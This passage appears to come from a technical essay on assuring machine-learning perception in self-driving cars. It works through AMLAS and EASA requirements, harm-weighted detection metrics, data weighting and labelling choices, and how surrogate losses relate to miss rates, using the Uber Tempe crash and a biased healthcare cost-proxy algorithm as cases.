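      - Justification J2.2: {why the method of validation is good enough}.
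      - Solution Sn2.1: {validation results}.

G2.2, G2.4 and G2.5 are about the trained model. Developers support them later with test results, one claim per requirement, and with separate arguments about the data and training. All three could be true even if every threshold were badly chosen, because only G2.3 connects the thresholds to the crossing.

The reason for choosing 0.93 would go in J2.1. Developers should also use J2.1 to say which allocated requirements they could not fully translate, such as a real-time deadline. A deadline depends on the hardware as well as the model, and engineers have to deal with it elsewhere in the safety process. But a GSN justification needs no evidence beneath it, so a developer could write "this figure follows earlier work" in J2.1 and the pattern would look complete. Any evidence that the figure is adequate has to come from the validation results under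 G2.3.

### What expert review and simulation can detect

Hawkins and colleagues name two common ways to validate the requirements. Domain experts can review the documents to judge whether the requirements will deliver the intended safe operation, or engineers can build a simulated system that meets the requirements and observe how it behaves in a set of scenarios.

Reviewers are well placed to notice when a requirement doesn't mean what its authors intended. Someone reading the 10% limit should ask what happens when the detector produces no box, and a braking engineer can check whether 50 metres is enough on a wet road. It is harder to judge whether a threshold is set at the right value, and I doubt many experts could tell by reading whether 0.93 is safe and 0.90 is not. Reviewers from the same company may also share the authors' assumptions.

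Simulation is much better suited to magnitudes. Engineers can raise the simulated miss rate from 1% to 20% and see at what rate the car starts hitting people. This is probably the best evidence for a threshold they can get before there is a real detector to test. But many different detectors can meet the same requirement. If the simulated detector misses a random 7% of people in each frame, the car will hit fewer people than if it misses the same 7% in every frame. To validate the requirement, engineers would have to simulate the worst detector it permits, which AMLAS does not explicitly require.

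The two methods can also fail together. If everyone on the project assumes that pedestrians cross only at crossings, the reviewers will accept a requirement that mentions only crossings, and the programmers will make every simulated pedestrian use one.

### The semantic gap, and a requirement that left someone out

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace the semantic gap between intention and specification to three sources:

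- The environment is complex and unpredictable. City streets hold too many kinds of road user for anyone to specify completely, and people may change how they behave once automated cars are common.
- The system is itself complex and unpredictable. A detector might give an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and 26% in the next, although a person could see no difference between the two.
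- People hand over decisions that used to rest on human judgement. A driver knows without being told to slow down near a group of excited children, but the makers of a driverless car have to specify it or hope that the system learns it.

With machine learning, developers can supply examples of things that they cannot define. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets an intent that nobody has written down. EASA similarly says that in aviation it may be hard to describe the behaviour of data-driven systems fully by passing requirements down from the aircraft to its parts.

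The remedies that Burton and colleagues describe mostly shrink the task. Developers can restrict the car to mapped areas, use learned components only for narrow functions, or add other sensors and checks. Each remedy makes the specification easier to complete, but restricting the car to mapped areas gives up some of what it was meant to do, and adding sensors and checks increases cost.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that an omission in the specification can be dangerous. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification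 changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

The omission was only one of the causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's procedures for assessing risk. But the omission is what matters for choosing a metric. If engineers had measured how reliably the software recognised pedestrians at crosswalks, a perfect score would have been no evidence that it could recognise Herzberg, who was crossing elsewhere. A test set built from the same requirement would have contained no pedestrians outside crosswalks.

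In AMLAS, claims G2.1 to G2.5 could all hold even if assumption A1.1, that the system requirements are correct, were false. York covers the system level in separate guidance, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, most recently version 1.1 (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The hypothetical detector in Gauerhof and colleagues' work assumes, much as Uber's design did, that people step into the road only at the crossing, but Gauerhof and colleagues state this assumption, so reviewers can challenge it.

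### Weighting errors by the harm they do

Even with the right requirement, a metric that counts errors can rank two models in the wrong order, because it treats a 40 mph sign misread as 30 like one misread as 70. A harm-weighted metric gives each kind of error its own cost:

$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(y_i,\hat y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the true sign, $\hat y_i$ is the model's reading, and $c$ is zero for a correct reading and larger for a more dangerous mistake. The ordinary error rate is the special case in which $c$ is 1 for every mistake.

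Suppose, over 1,000 signs marked 40, model A misreads ten as 30 and model B misreads four as 70. A has the higher error rate, at 1% against 0.4%. If misreading a sign as 70 is 20 times as harmful as misreading it as 30, A has a harm-weighted score of 0.01 and B has 0.08, so B is much worse. The factor of 20 is a disputable judgement, but B is worse for any factor above 2.5. Developers may therefore not need precise harm weights to choose between models, although they would need them to set a threshold.

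For an object detector, the harm also depends on where the object is and how the detector misplaces it. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), which penalises a predicted box for leaving part of the real object uncovered or for placing it too far away:

$$\mathrm{USC}=\frac{\mathrm{area}(P\cap G)}{\mathrm{area}(G)}\times\left[\prod_{i=1}^{3}\min\!\left(1,\frac{d_i^{G}}{d_i^{P}}\right)\right]^{1/3}$$

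$P$ and $G$ are the predicted and true boxes as they appear in the car's forward view, so the first factor is the share of the real object that the prediction covers. In the second factor, $d_i^{G}$ and $d_i^{P}$ are the true and predicted distances to the object's nearest point and its visible left and right corners. (The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but only "min" fits the description.) If a truck is 20 metres away and the prediction puts all three points at 25 metres, the second factor is 0.8. If the prediction puts them at 16 metres, the factor is 1, because the car would merely brake early.

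Averaging USC over detected objects, and then over object types, gives a score called mAUSC. Liao and colleagues average that with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a standard score from a public driving dataset, to obtain NDS-USC. In an earlier study, they had compared such scores with how often a simulated car collided when it relied on each detector. The correlations, ignoring sign, were:

| Metric | Correlation with simulated collision rate |
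|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

G2.3 needs this kind of evidence because it connects a metric to collisions. The evidence also suggests that mAP, the metric in the stop-sign example, is a rather weak guide to collisions. USC, the geometric score, barely improves on NDS by itself, and most of the gain comes from combining the two. A likely reason is that USC scores only objects that the detector found, while NDS also reflects missed objects and false alarms.

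I would like to see the result repeated by a team that did not design the metric. Developers would also still have to find what value of NDS-USC is safe enough, because a high correlation doesn't provide a threshold. USC gives the maximum score to a box that is too big and too close, so developers would need to check separately for unnecessary braking.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in physical units. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, and take the highest value reached while the detector is missing it. For a stationary person at distance $R$, a car travelling at speed $v$ with reaction time $t$ needs a deceleration of

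$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-vt)}$$

Kaul and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and treat 10 m/s² as the hardest a car can brake. At 60 km/h, a car that detects a person 50 metres away has to brake at about 3.1 m/s² to stop in time. At 25 metres it needs 6.9 m/s², and below about 19 metres it needs more than 10 m/s². Missing someone at 50 metres therefore does little harm if the detector finds them at 45, but a plain count of misses would treat that miss the same as one at 15 metres.

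The measure for false alarms is the total speed that the car would lose through unnecessary braking. In one recording, a phantom object persisted for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any frame, but the total speed loss would have been about 26 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues set thresholds for a critical error, and 65% to 93% of the errors on two public driving datasets fell below them. If those thresholds are reasonable, most of the mistakes in a plain error count would have required little of the car, and a detector could make far fewer errors without becoming much safer.

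The braking metric does not account for what the car would hit, so a missed child scores the same as a missed van at the same position and speed. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes the potential damage from a collision in its score, which brings it closer to expected harm. None of these scores can replace an argument about the whole car. Kaul and colleagues present theirs as a way to find failures worth examining, and *EPSM* (2025), which combines errors about objects and lanes, warns that its metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. Developers can also use such weights in the loss function, but they would then need separate evidence that training on them works.

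### EASA's route from metric to failure probability

EASA's *Concept Paper* makes the choice of metrics part of the safety assessment. Under Objective SA-01, applicants should perform this assessment for every AI-based system and address whatever is specific to machine learning. The anticipated means of compliance say that applicants should choose metrics that show how reliable the component is. If the assessment is quantitative, those metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each of the component's failure modes.

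For the crossing detector, one such failure would be producing no box for a person within 50 metres. The applicant would set a provisional threshold and work out the probability of failure it implies. Models usually do worse on new data than on the data used to develop them, so the applicant would add a margin for the difference. The applicant would then calculate how later processing, such as the three-in-five rule, changes the probability, and look for parts of the ODD where errors are unusually common, before settling the safety requirements.

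EASA suggests that the error itself could be defined by a metric "commensurate with the safety hazard", which is close to harm weighting. It cautions that such errors are averages, and acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs more research. Partly because experience is limited, EASA will at first accept only applications that keep machine learning out of the items with the highest assurance levels.

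Under Objective DA-02, applicants should capture in writing at least the safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements on the component, along with other non-functional requirements such as scalability. They should then validate each requirement under Objective DA-07. EASA considers that traditional development methods already cover this step, and it adds only one means of compliance, which is mainly an expert review of the ODD. The review includes checking whether the ODD's parameters are correct and complete and whether the ODD is consistent with the functional requirements.

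AMLAS is clearer about what the requirements mean, because G2.3 is a separate claim that a critic can challenge. EASA gives applicants a better way to calculate a number. A developer could use EASA's calculation as evidence under G2.3 and check the result with a simulation. The developer would then have a reason for choosing 0.93 or, quite possibly, a different figure.

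## Data and labels as part of the objective

Engineers who can defend their threshold for the crossing detector still have to choose which images the detector learns from and what the annotators should mark on them. Both choices change the quantity that training minimises, even if the loss formula stays the same.

### How frequency becomes weight

The training formula averages the loss over $n$ examples. Sorting the examples by situation (people standing, people in heavy rain, running children and so on) gives the same average in a different form:

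$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar L_k(h)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples of situation $k$, and $\bar L_k(h)$ is the model's average loss on them. Each situation counts in proportion to its share of the data.

In a training set of 100,000 frames with one pedestrian in each, 100 frames (0.1%) might show a running child. If the detector gives ordinary pedestrians a probability of 0.9 and running children a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 0.11 for each ordinary pedestrian and 2.3 for each running child. Recognising the children as well as everyone else would lower the average loss by only about 0.002. Reducing the loss on ordinary pedestrians by about 2% would lower the average just as much, with no improvement on running children.

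If the engineers include each of the 100 frames ten times, running children make up 1,000 of 100,900 examples, just under 1%. Recognising them would then lower $L$ as much as cutting the loss on everyone else by about a fifth. This changes the objective even though the formula for $L$ stays the same. Multiplying the loss on the 100 frames by ten instead would have much the same effect.

Ten copies of a frame contain no more information than one. A thousand frames of different children would carry the same weight in the loss as 100 frames repeated ten times, but would show many more clothes, gaits and backgrounds. The example weights also matter less if the network can fit every example, because a model with zero loss everywhere minimises any weighted average of the losses. They matter most where reducing the loss on some examples raises it on others, for instance because the images are ambiguous.

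Duplicating training frames can change when a car brakes, which makes it a safety decision. Suppose a blurred shape at the kerb is a running child in one frame out of 20 and a litter bin in the other 19. The average loss is lowest when the detector gives such shapes a 0.05 probability of being a pedestrian. If the engineers include the child's frame ten times, that probability rises to 10/29, or about 0.34. A car that brakes for anything above 0.3 will now brake for all of these shapes, including 19 bins for every child. That may well be the right trade-off.

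### The data stage of AMLAS

In Stage 3 of AMLAS, the data management stage, Hawkins and colleagues ask for data requirements of four kinds:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the setting in which the model will work. A car's training images should come from a camera mounted roughly where the car's own camera will be, which rules out aerial views.
- Completeness is how well the data cover the ways in which that setting varies, such as sunlight, cloud, headlights on a rural road and street lighting in a town.
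- Accuracy concerns how faithfully the samples and their labels represent the truth.
- Balance is the distribution of samples, over classes and over features such as weather or gender.

Their example for balance is a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data. If every record counted equally, women's records had only 6.4% of the weight in the average loss, although doctors would use the model for both sexes. A data set can underrepresent one sex even if it has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

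The pattern for the stage looks roughly like this:

- Goal G3.1: The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - Strategy S3.1: Argue over the {data requirements}.
    - Goal G3.2: The data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements.
      - Solution Sn3.1: {data requirements justification report}.
    - Goal G3.3: The data satisfy the data requirements.
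      - Context: {data generation log}.
      - Strategy S3.2: Argue over relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
        - Solutions: {validation results for each}.

G3.3 is easier to support than G3.2 because engineers can count images and inspect labels. The data generation log also helps, since it records what they collected, altered and added, and why. For G3.2, they write a justification report to show that data meeting the requirements would preserve the intent of the safety requirements. The report may draw on expert review and statistical analysis.

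G3.2 is only the claim that the data make a satisfactory model possible, and Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee one. In the training formula, G3.2 requires some acceptable $h$ to be attainable, whereas the adequacy claim is about $\hat h$, the model that training returns. With 100 running children among 100,000 frames, an acceptable detector may exist while the training algorithm returns one that misses them. G3.2 could therefore be true both before and after the engineers copied the children's frames, although the two objectives differ.

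The two claims also need different evidence. One successful training run would prove that a satisfactory model is possible with that data set, even if nine other runs failed, but those nine failures would refute the adequacy claim. G3.2 is still worth arguing because it fails if the data contain no running children or the annotators never marked them, and no loss function could repair either fault. Establishing G3.2 rules out such faults but does not show that the objective is adequate.

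### What the stop-sign example does to the weights

Paterson and colleagues fill in this stage for their stop-sign detector, and the example shows how ordinary data decisions alter the objective.

For relevance, they require images like those from the car's own camera, showing signs found on UK roads. Their images were taken in Germany with a different camera. They argue that the two cameras have the same resolution and perform comparably, and they propose to remove images of signs that do not apply in Britain. But traffic in Germany keeps to the right, so the remaining signs will mostly be on the opposite side of the road from where a British car would encounter them. Removing foreign signs doesn't fix this, so the case would also need to explain why the detector won't learn to depend on a sign's position in the frame.

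For balance, Paterson and colleagues require an equal number of samples for every sign in the highway code. They merge the rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard some of the plentiful speed-limit signs. This makes the class sizes more even, but the three safety requirements in the example are all about stop signs, and they don't imply that a stop sign should count exactly as much as a deer warning. Discarding speed-limit signs also lowers the weight of a class in which Paterson and colleagues themselves identify a dangerous confusion, between 30 mph and 60 mph. Equal numbers may be a sensible default, but the justification report would have to explain why the classes should have equal weight when their hazards differ.

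Merging the wildlife signs changes the labels as well as the weights. The loss no longer depends on which animal a sign shows, so it does not train the detector to tell them apart. This is harmless if the car slows down for all of these signs.

To make the data complete, they require samples of every viable combination of the conditions in their robustness requirement. Their data contain too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. The objective then includes a term for performance in simulated rain, and the assurance case must include an argument that simulated rain looks enough like real rain. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and to show that these gaps do not matter for safety. The same question arises when an agent learns entirely in a simulator.

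### EASA's data requirements and the hypercube method

Under Objective DA-04, EASA asks applicants to write data quality requirements for all data they use in training, testing and verification. The listed requirements cover relevance, origin, annotation, format, accuracy, resolution, traceability, protection from corruption, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets, but not balance. The means of compliance add timeliness, which is the degree of confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use.

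The data management objectives then follow the data through the project:

- DM-02: The applicant ensures that the labels satisfy the quality requirements. If a supplier does the labelling, the applicant decides what quality the supplier must reach.
- DM-03 and DM-04: The applicant defines how to prepare the data and documents the cleaning, such as filling in missing values and dealing with outliers.
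- DM-05: Where engineers convert raw data into chosen features, such as positions and times into speeds, the applicant documents the conversion.
- DM-06: The applicant divides the data into separate training, validation and test sets.
- DM-07: The applicant verifies the data against the requirements throughout.

Engineers sometimes delete outliers as part of DM-04. This gives the deleted examples a weight of zero, which can undo the rest of the data work. For example, a recorded pedestrian sprinting across the road may look like a tracking error. Under DM-07, EASA lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" among the sources of error and bias that applicants should look for.

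EASA describes a way to check completeness by dividing the input space into hypercubes, which are boxes with more than three dimensions. Each operating parameter is one dimension, and the engineers choose how finely to divide it. For the crossing detector, they might use five bands of distance, three levels of light, four levels of rain and four kinds of movement, which makes 240 boxes. They then count the images in each box. An empty box means that no image shows that combination of conditions.

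The number of combinations grows quickly. The stop-sign example has 1,728, so the engineers would need at least 51,840 images to have 30 of each. Ordinary driving doesn't supply the combinations evenly. If one turns up once in 100,000 frames, the engineers would need about three million frames to expect 30 examples of it. In practice they would have to stage the scene, simulate it or alter existing images.

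A full box can also be misleading. Its 30 frames may all come from one second of video of the same child. A single distance band from 0 to 50 metres would hide the shortage of distant pedestrians in the videos that Gauerhof and colleagues used. The count also covers only the parameters someone thought to list. EASA accepts that nobody can codify every background an image might have, and expects completeness to require several methods, judged case by case, and a good deal of expert work. The method is most useful for finding gaps, and a grid without any is fairly weak evidence that the data has none.

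### Representative data or enriched data

Developers may want the training data to mirror real traffic, or to contain many more hazards than real traffic does. EASA's means of compliance for DM-07 support both aims, though they conflict. For completeness, one suggestion is to project the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and check that the points are evenly spread, thinning dense clusters and adding examples to fill gaps. For representativeness, the data should follow "the right distribution", which applicants can check with statistical tests.

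The enriched crossing data would fail such a test against ordinary traffic. In a representative set of 100,900 frames, about 101 would show running children, but the enriched set has 1,000. A chi-square test, which measures the mismatch between expected and observed counts, gives a value of about 8,000, and values above 3.84 normally count as significant. An applicant can avoid the contradiction by stating beforehand which distribution is right for each data set. EASA recommends setting the requirements for choosing a technique in advance, so that applicants do not justify their results afterwards.

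In the formula for expected harm, a situation's weight depends on how often it occurs and how much harm an error does there. Representative training data reflect only the frequency. Including running children ten times as often amounts to a claim that an error on a running child does about ten times the harm of an ordinary error, perhaps because the car has less time to react. The braking calculation that Kaul and colleagues use for missed objects could help support such a factor. Engineers may also enrich the data because 100 children are too few to learn from, whatever their weight. New images help with that but copies do not, so engineers should state in the safety case which reason applies.

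Representative data are easier to defend when errors do similar harm in most situations, or when a later component treats the detector's outputs as real probabilities, as the litter-bin example suggests. The assurance case would then have to show that rare situations still have enough examples, and give results for each situation separately. Hawkins and colleagues allow unbalanced data where a balanced set is impossible, provided developers record the imbalance and justify it for the intended use.

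A case for enriched data must justify the amount of enrichment, give evidence that performance in ordinary traffic has not suffered too much, and address the source of the extra examples. Hawkins and colleagues describe a data set in which simulated images contain a higher proportion of hazardous scenes than real ones, and warn that a model may fit the simulator's visual artefacts instead of the features that make a scene dangerous. If most hazardous images are simulated and most safe ones are real, a network can lower its loss by learning to recognise the simulator, much as a skin-lesion classifier can learn to rely on ink marks around the lesions. Simulating many safe scenes as well would make this shortcut much less effective, and an assessor can check whether the developers did so.

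Paterson and colleagues say that the data for final verification need to be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, and that they will tend to over-represent difficult cases. The overall score on these data therefore does not estimate performance on the road. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 test pedestrians are running children, and the detector misses 20% of them and 2% of everyone else. The raw miss rate is 3.8%. If running children are 0.1% of the pedestrians the car will meet, the miss rate on the road should be about 2.02%. Both figures are correct, but neither can substitute for the 20% miss rate for running children.

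### The label as a choice of target

Training brings the model's output closer to $y_i$, the label an annotator assigned. For a group of images that the model cannot tell apart, the loss is lowest when the output equals the share that annotators labelled as pedestrians, whatever the true share is. If annotators overlook one pedestrian in ten at random, the best output for a clear pedestrian is 0.9, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 will still report every clear pedestrian. If they never label people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, the best output for a wheelchair user is zero. Training on more images from the same annotators would reinforce this error, and testing against labels with the same error would count it as correct. Knowing which kinds of images are mislabelled is therefore much more informative than knowing the overall rate of label errors.

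Even careful annotators need someone to define the correct label. Hawkins and colleagues give an example requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 centimetres. Because a person has width, their example labelling rule records the part of the person nearest the road. If an annotator instead marked the centre of someone half a metre across, the label could be off by up to 25 centimetres, half the tolerance, before the detector made any error. Similarly, Paterson and colleagues require the box around a stop sign to contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. If a branch covers half a sign, a detector that boxes only the visible half overlaps the label by 50% and would fail a strict overlap test.

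To show how much labels matter, Hawkins and colleagues cite *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Hawkins and colleagues report that one model made 30% fewer errors, in relative terms, after the labels were switched from a majority vote of three retinal specialists to a consensus the same specialists reached through discussion. The study's networks are now outdated, but the disagreement between its human graders does not depend on the network.

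The three specialists graded 1,958 photographs of the retina on a five-point scale, first independently and then by discussing every disagreement until they reached consensus. Working alone, each specialist found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote identified 88.1%, so majority labels would have marked about one such case in eight as milder than it was.

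Many errors were systematic. Krause and colleagues reviewed the majority vote of three ophthalmologists on the same photographs and attributed 36% of its errors to missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 20% to artefacts. Artefacts often come from dust or a flaw in the lens, so they recur across many images and a network can learn them. The specialists also found that the standard definitions were unclear at the boundaries between grades. They had to refine those boundaries before they could agree, which meant partly deciding what the target should be.

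The 30% figure is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because much of it may reflect better labels in the evaluation rather than a change in what the network learned from each image. Krause and colleagues trained the network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary, non-adjudicated labels. They used consensus labels on 3,737 images to choose settings such as the image resolution, and on the 1,958 photographs for the final evaluation.

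Better evaluation labels can still change the model that developers end up with. When Krause and colleagues judged the detection of mild or worse disease by majority vote, raising the image resolution seemed to improve performance by only about 1%. When they judged it by consensus, the same change raised the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) from 0.952 to 0.984. Developers with only the majority labels might have decided that higher resolution wasn't worthwhile. A developer who can't afford expert consensus on every training image may thus gain a good deal from a few thousand carefully labelled ones, and a safety case should record which images got the better labels.

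### When cost stood in for need

A label can accurately record the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The goal was to find people with complex health needs, but the developers trained the program to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, which insurers record and which usually rise with illness.

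Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For its care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

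The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. A program that predicts cost correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

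To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target had less effect on predictive performance. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model, so a developer who looked only at cost would have preferred the model that was worse at identifying need.

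A set of cost records can be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate to the cent, and so seem to meet AMLAS's four criteria, yet still be a poor measure of illness. Adding more Black patients would not correct the error, because their costs would also be low for their level of illness. G3.2 might even hold, because the same records contained the diagnoses from which Obermeyer and colleagues built a better label. A reviewer would catch the problem by asking whether the label measures what the safety requirement is about. That question belongs under accuracy, but someone checking for clerical mistakes could easily miss it. Developers who train a system on people's ratings of its answers face the same question.

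The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health has no single, precise measure. A developer can at least compare a proxy with something closer to the real target, separately for each group that matters, as that study did with laboratory results. For the crossing detector, engineers could place people at surveyed positions on a test track and check whether the annotators' boxes match those positions, for children and wheelchair users as well as for adults on foot.

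Human oversight did little to compensate for the cost label. Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile of the score and could recommend them for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score would have given 26.9%. A safety case that relies on a person to correct for a poor target would need evidence that the person does so.

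## Showing that the loss function serves the safety metric

Suppose the makers of the crossing detector have justified their limit on the miss rate and collected good images with accurate labels. They still have to choose a loss function, and they need a reason to think that lowering the loss will also lower the miss rate.

### What EASA and AMLAS ask about the loss

EASA's Objective LM-02 lists eleven things for applicants to settle about training, including the model family, the activation functions and how to set the initial parameters. One is "cost/loss function selection describing the link to the performance metrics". The means of compliance add that applicants should describe in their planning documents how they selected and validated these requirements. A strict assessor could read "validated" as requiring applicants to show that the link holds, but EASA doesn't say what would be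 sufficient to show this.

Some later objectives produce useful records. Under LM-05, applicants record training curves for both the loss and the error metrics, so an assessor could see whether the miss rate stopped falling while the loss kept going down. EASA does not ask applicants to explain such a gap. Under LM-09, they must explain any divergence between the metrics they use on the test data and those they used for the generalisation bounds (limits on how much worse a model may do on new data). This would catch an applicant who bounded one kind of error and reported another, but the comparison need not involve the loss. For LM-11, applicants analyse how stable training is under changes such as a different random initialisation, so they will probably have several trained models to compare anyway.

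The AMLAS pattern for Stage 4, model learning, looks roughly like this (the numbering skips G4.4):

- Goal G4.1: The development of the learnt model is sufficient.
  - Strategy S4.1: Argue over the internal tests and the development approach.
    - Goal G4.2: The selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data.
      - Justification J4.1: {why the test results are good enough evidence}.
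      - Solution Sn4.1: {internal test results}.
    - Goal G4.3: The development approach is sufficient.
      - Goal G4.5: The type of model is appropriate.
      - Goal G4.6: The model parameters are appropriate.
      - Goal G4.7: The development process is appropriate.
        - Solution for G4.5 to G4.7: {model development log}.

No goal mentions the loss. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify every key decision in the log, so a careful developer would defend the loss under G4.7. In their account of this stage, though, the loss appears only in two sample log entries. In one, the developers stop training when the loss has stayed nearly constant for ten iterations. That is a good time to stop only if the miss rate has also settled, which the entry doesn't cover.

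In the other entry, they add a penalty for the number of neurons, to get the simplest model that meets the safety requirements. A penalty like this can work against safety. In the earlier example with 100 running children in 100,000 frames, recognising the children lowered the average loss by only about 0.002. If the neurons needed to recognise them add more than 0.002 to the penalty, the objective is lower without those neurons. The internal tests would reveal this only if they included enough running children.

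The journal version of AMLAS has the same gap. Paterson and colleagues define a loss function in their background section, but their Stage 4 pattern keeps the same claims. In the stop-sign example, they choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because it has worked in similar settings. YOLO comes with its own loss, so developers who follow the example could adopt that loss without recording a decision about it.

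### How a lower loss can come with more misses

Training lowers a surrogate such as $-\ln p$ instead of the miss rate, and a detector with a lower loss can miss more people. Suppose there are ten pedestrians, and the detector reports anyone to whom it assigns a probability of at least 0.5. One version gives all ten a probability of 0.51. It misses nobody, and its average loss is 0.67. Another gives nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.4. It misses one person, but its average loss is only 0.10, so training would favour it.

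A low enough loss guarantees few misses. Each missed pedestrian adds at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69, to the total loss, so the miss rate can't exceed the average loss on pedestrians divided by 0.69. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, gives the general rule that if a loss is never negative and is at least 1 for every error, its average is at least the error rate. An average loss of 0.048 on pedestrians would keep the miss rate below 7%.

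An assessor can check that derivation in a minute, but the condition is hard to meet. A detector that gives every pedestrian a probability of 0.9 misses nobody, yet its loss of 0.105 guarantees only that it misses at most 15%. The guarantee also requires the loss to be averaged over pedestrians alone. If one frame in 100 contains a pedestrian and the developers know only the average loss over all frames, that average has to be below about 0.0005. The guarantee holds only for the images on which the developers measured the loss.

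### What the calibration theorem guarantees

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising a surrogate also minimises errors. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image $X$ contains a pedestrian and $-1$ if it does not, and let the model give each image a score $f(X)$, whose sign is the model's answer. $R(f)$ is the probability of a wrong answer, and $R_\phi(f)=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Yf(X))]$ is the expected value of the surrogate loss $\phi$. $R^*$ and $R_\phi^*$ are the lowest values that any function could reach. Then

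$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big)\ \le\ R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $\psi$ is a function that depends only on the choice of loss. The right-hand side is the excess loss, and $R(f)-R^*$ is the excess error, meaning errors beyond the unavoidable ones.

The inequality is informative exactly when the loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that whenever one answer is more probable than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The excess error then goes to zero as the excess loss does. *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014) shows that a convex loss, whose graph never curves downwards, is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. Written in terms of the score, $-\ln p$ becomes $\ln(1+e^{-Yf(X)})$, which has a slope of $-1/2$ at zero and is therefore calibrated.

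A loss that passes the test can still leave considerable room for error. For this loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is close to $\theta^2/2$, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of almost 20 percentage points. Lowering the bound to two points requires an excess loss of about 0.0002. Bartlett and colleagues proved that no better bound of this form holds for every distribution, although they get faster convergence when few images have nearly even odds of belonging to either class. More recent research, such as *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (2025), concerns bounds in which the excess error shrinks in proportion to the excess loss.

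Bartlett and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: a finite sample, a limited set of functions, and the surrogate loss. To isolate the error from the surrogate, they assume exact expectations and allow every measurable function, whereas developers face all three sources at once.

If the two versions of the detector above were the only models available, minimising the loss would select the one that misses a pedestrian, even though the loss is calibrated. A more flexible model could give all ten pedestrians 0.99, which would remove the conflict between the loss and the safety metric. Neural networks are very flexible, and *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) applies the theorem to them. But a loss that is convex in the score is usually not convex in a network's parameters, so training may not reach the minimum.

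Developers also can only estimate the excess loss from the images they have, because it is an average over everything the car might meet. A network can fit 100 frames of running children perfectly and still fail on the next child. Both sides of the inequality also refer to the same distribution, so a low excess loss in daylight puts no limit on errors in fog.

The theorem also compares the model with the best possible model, which may not be good enough. If many children at the kerb look just like litter bins, $R^*$ could be too high for safety. $R$ also counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which a safety metric usually should not do.

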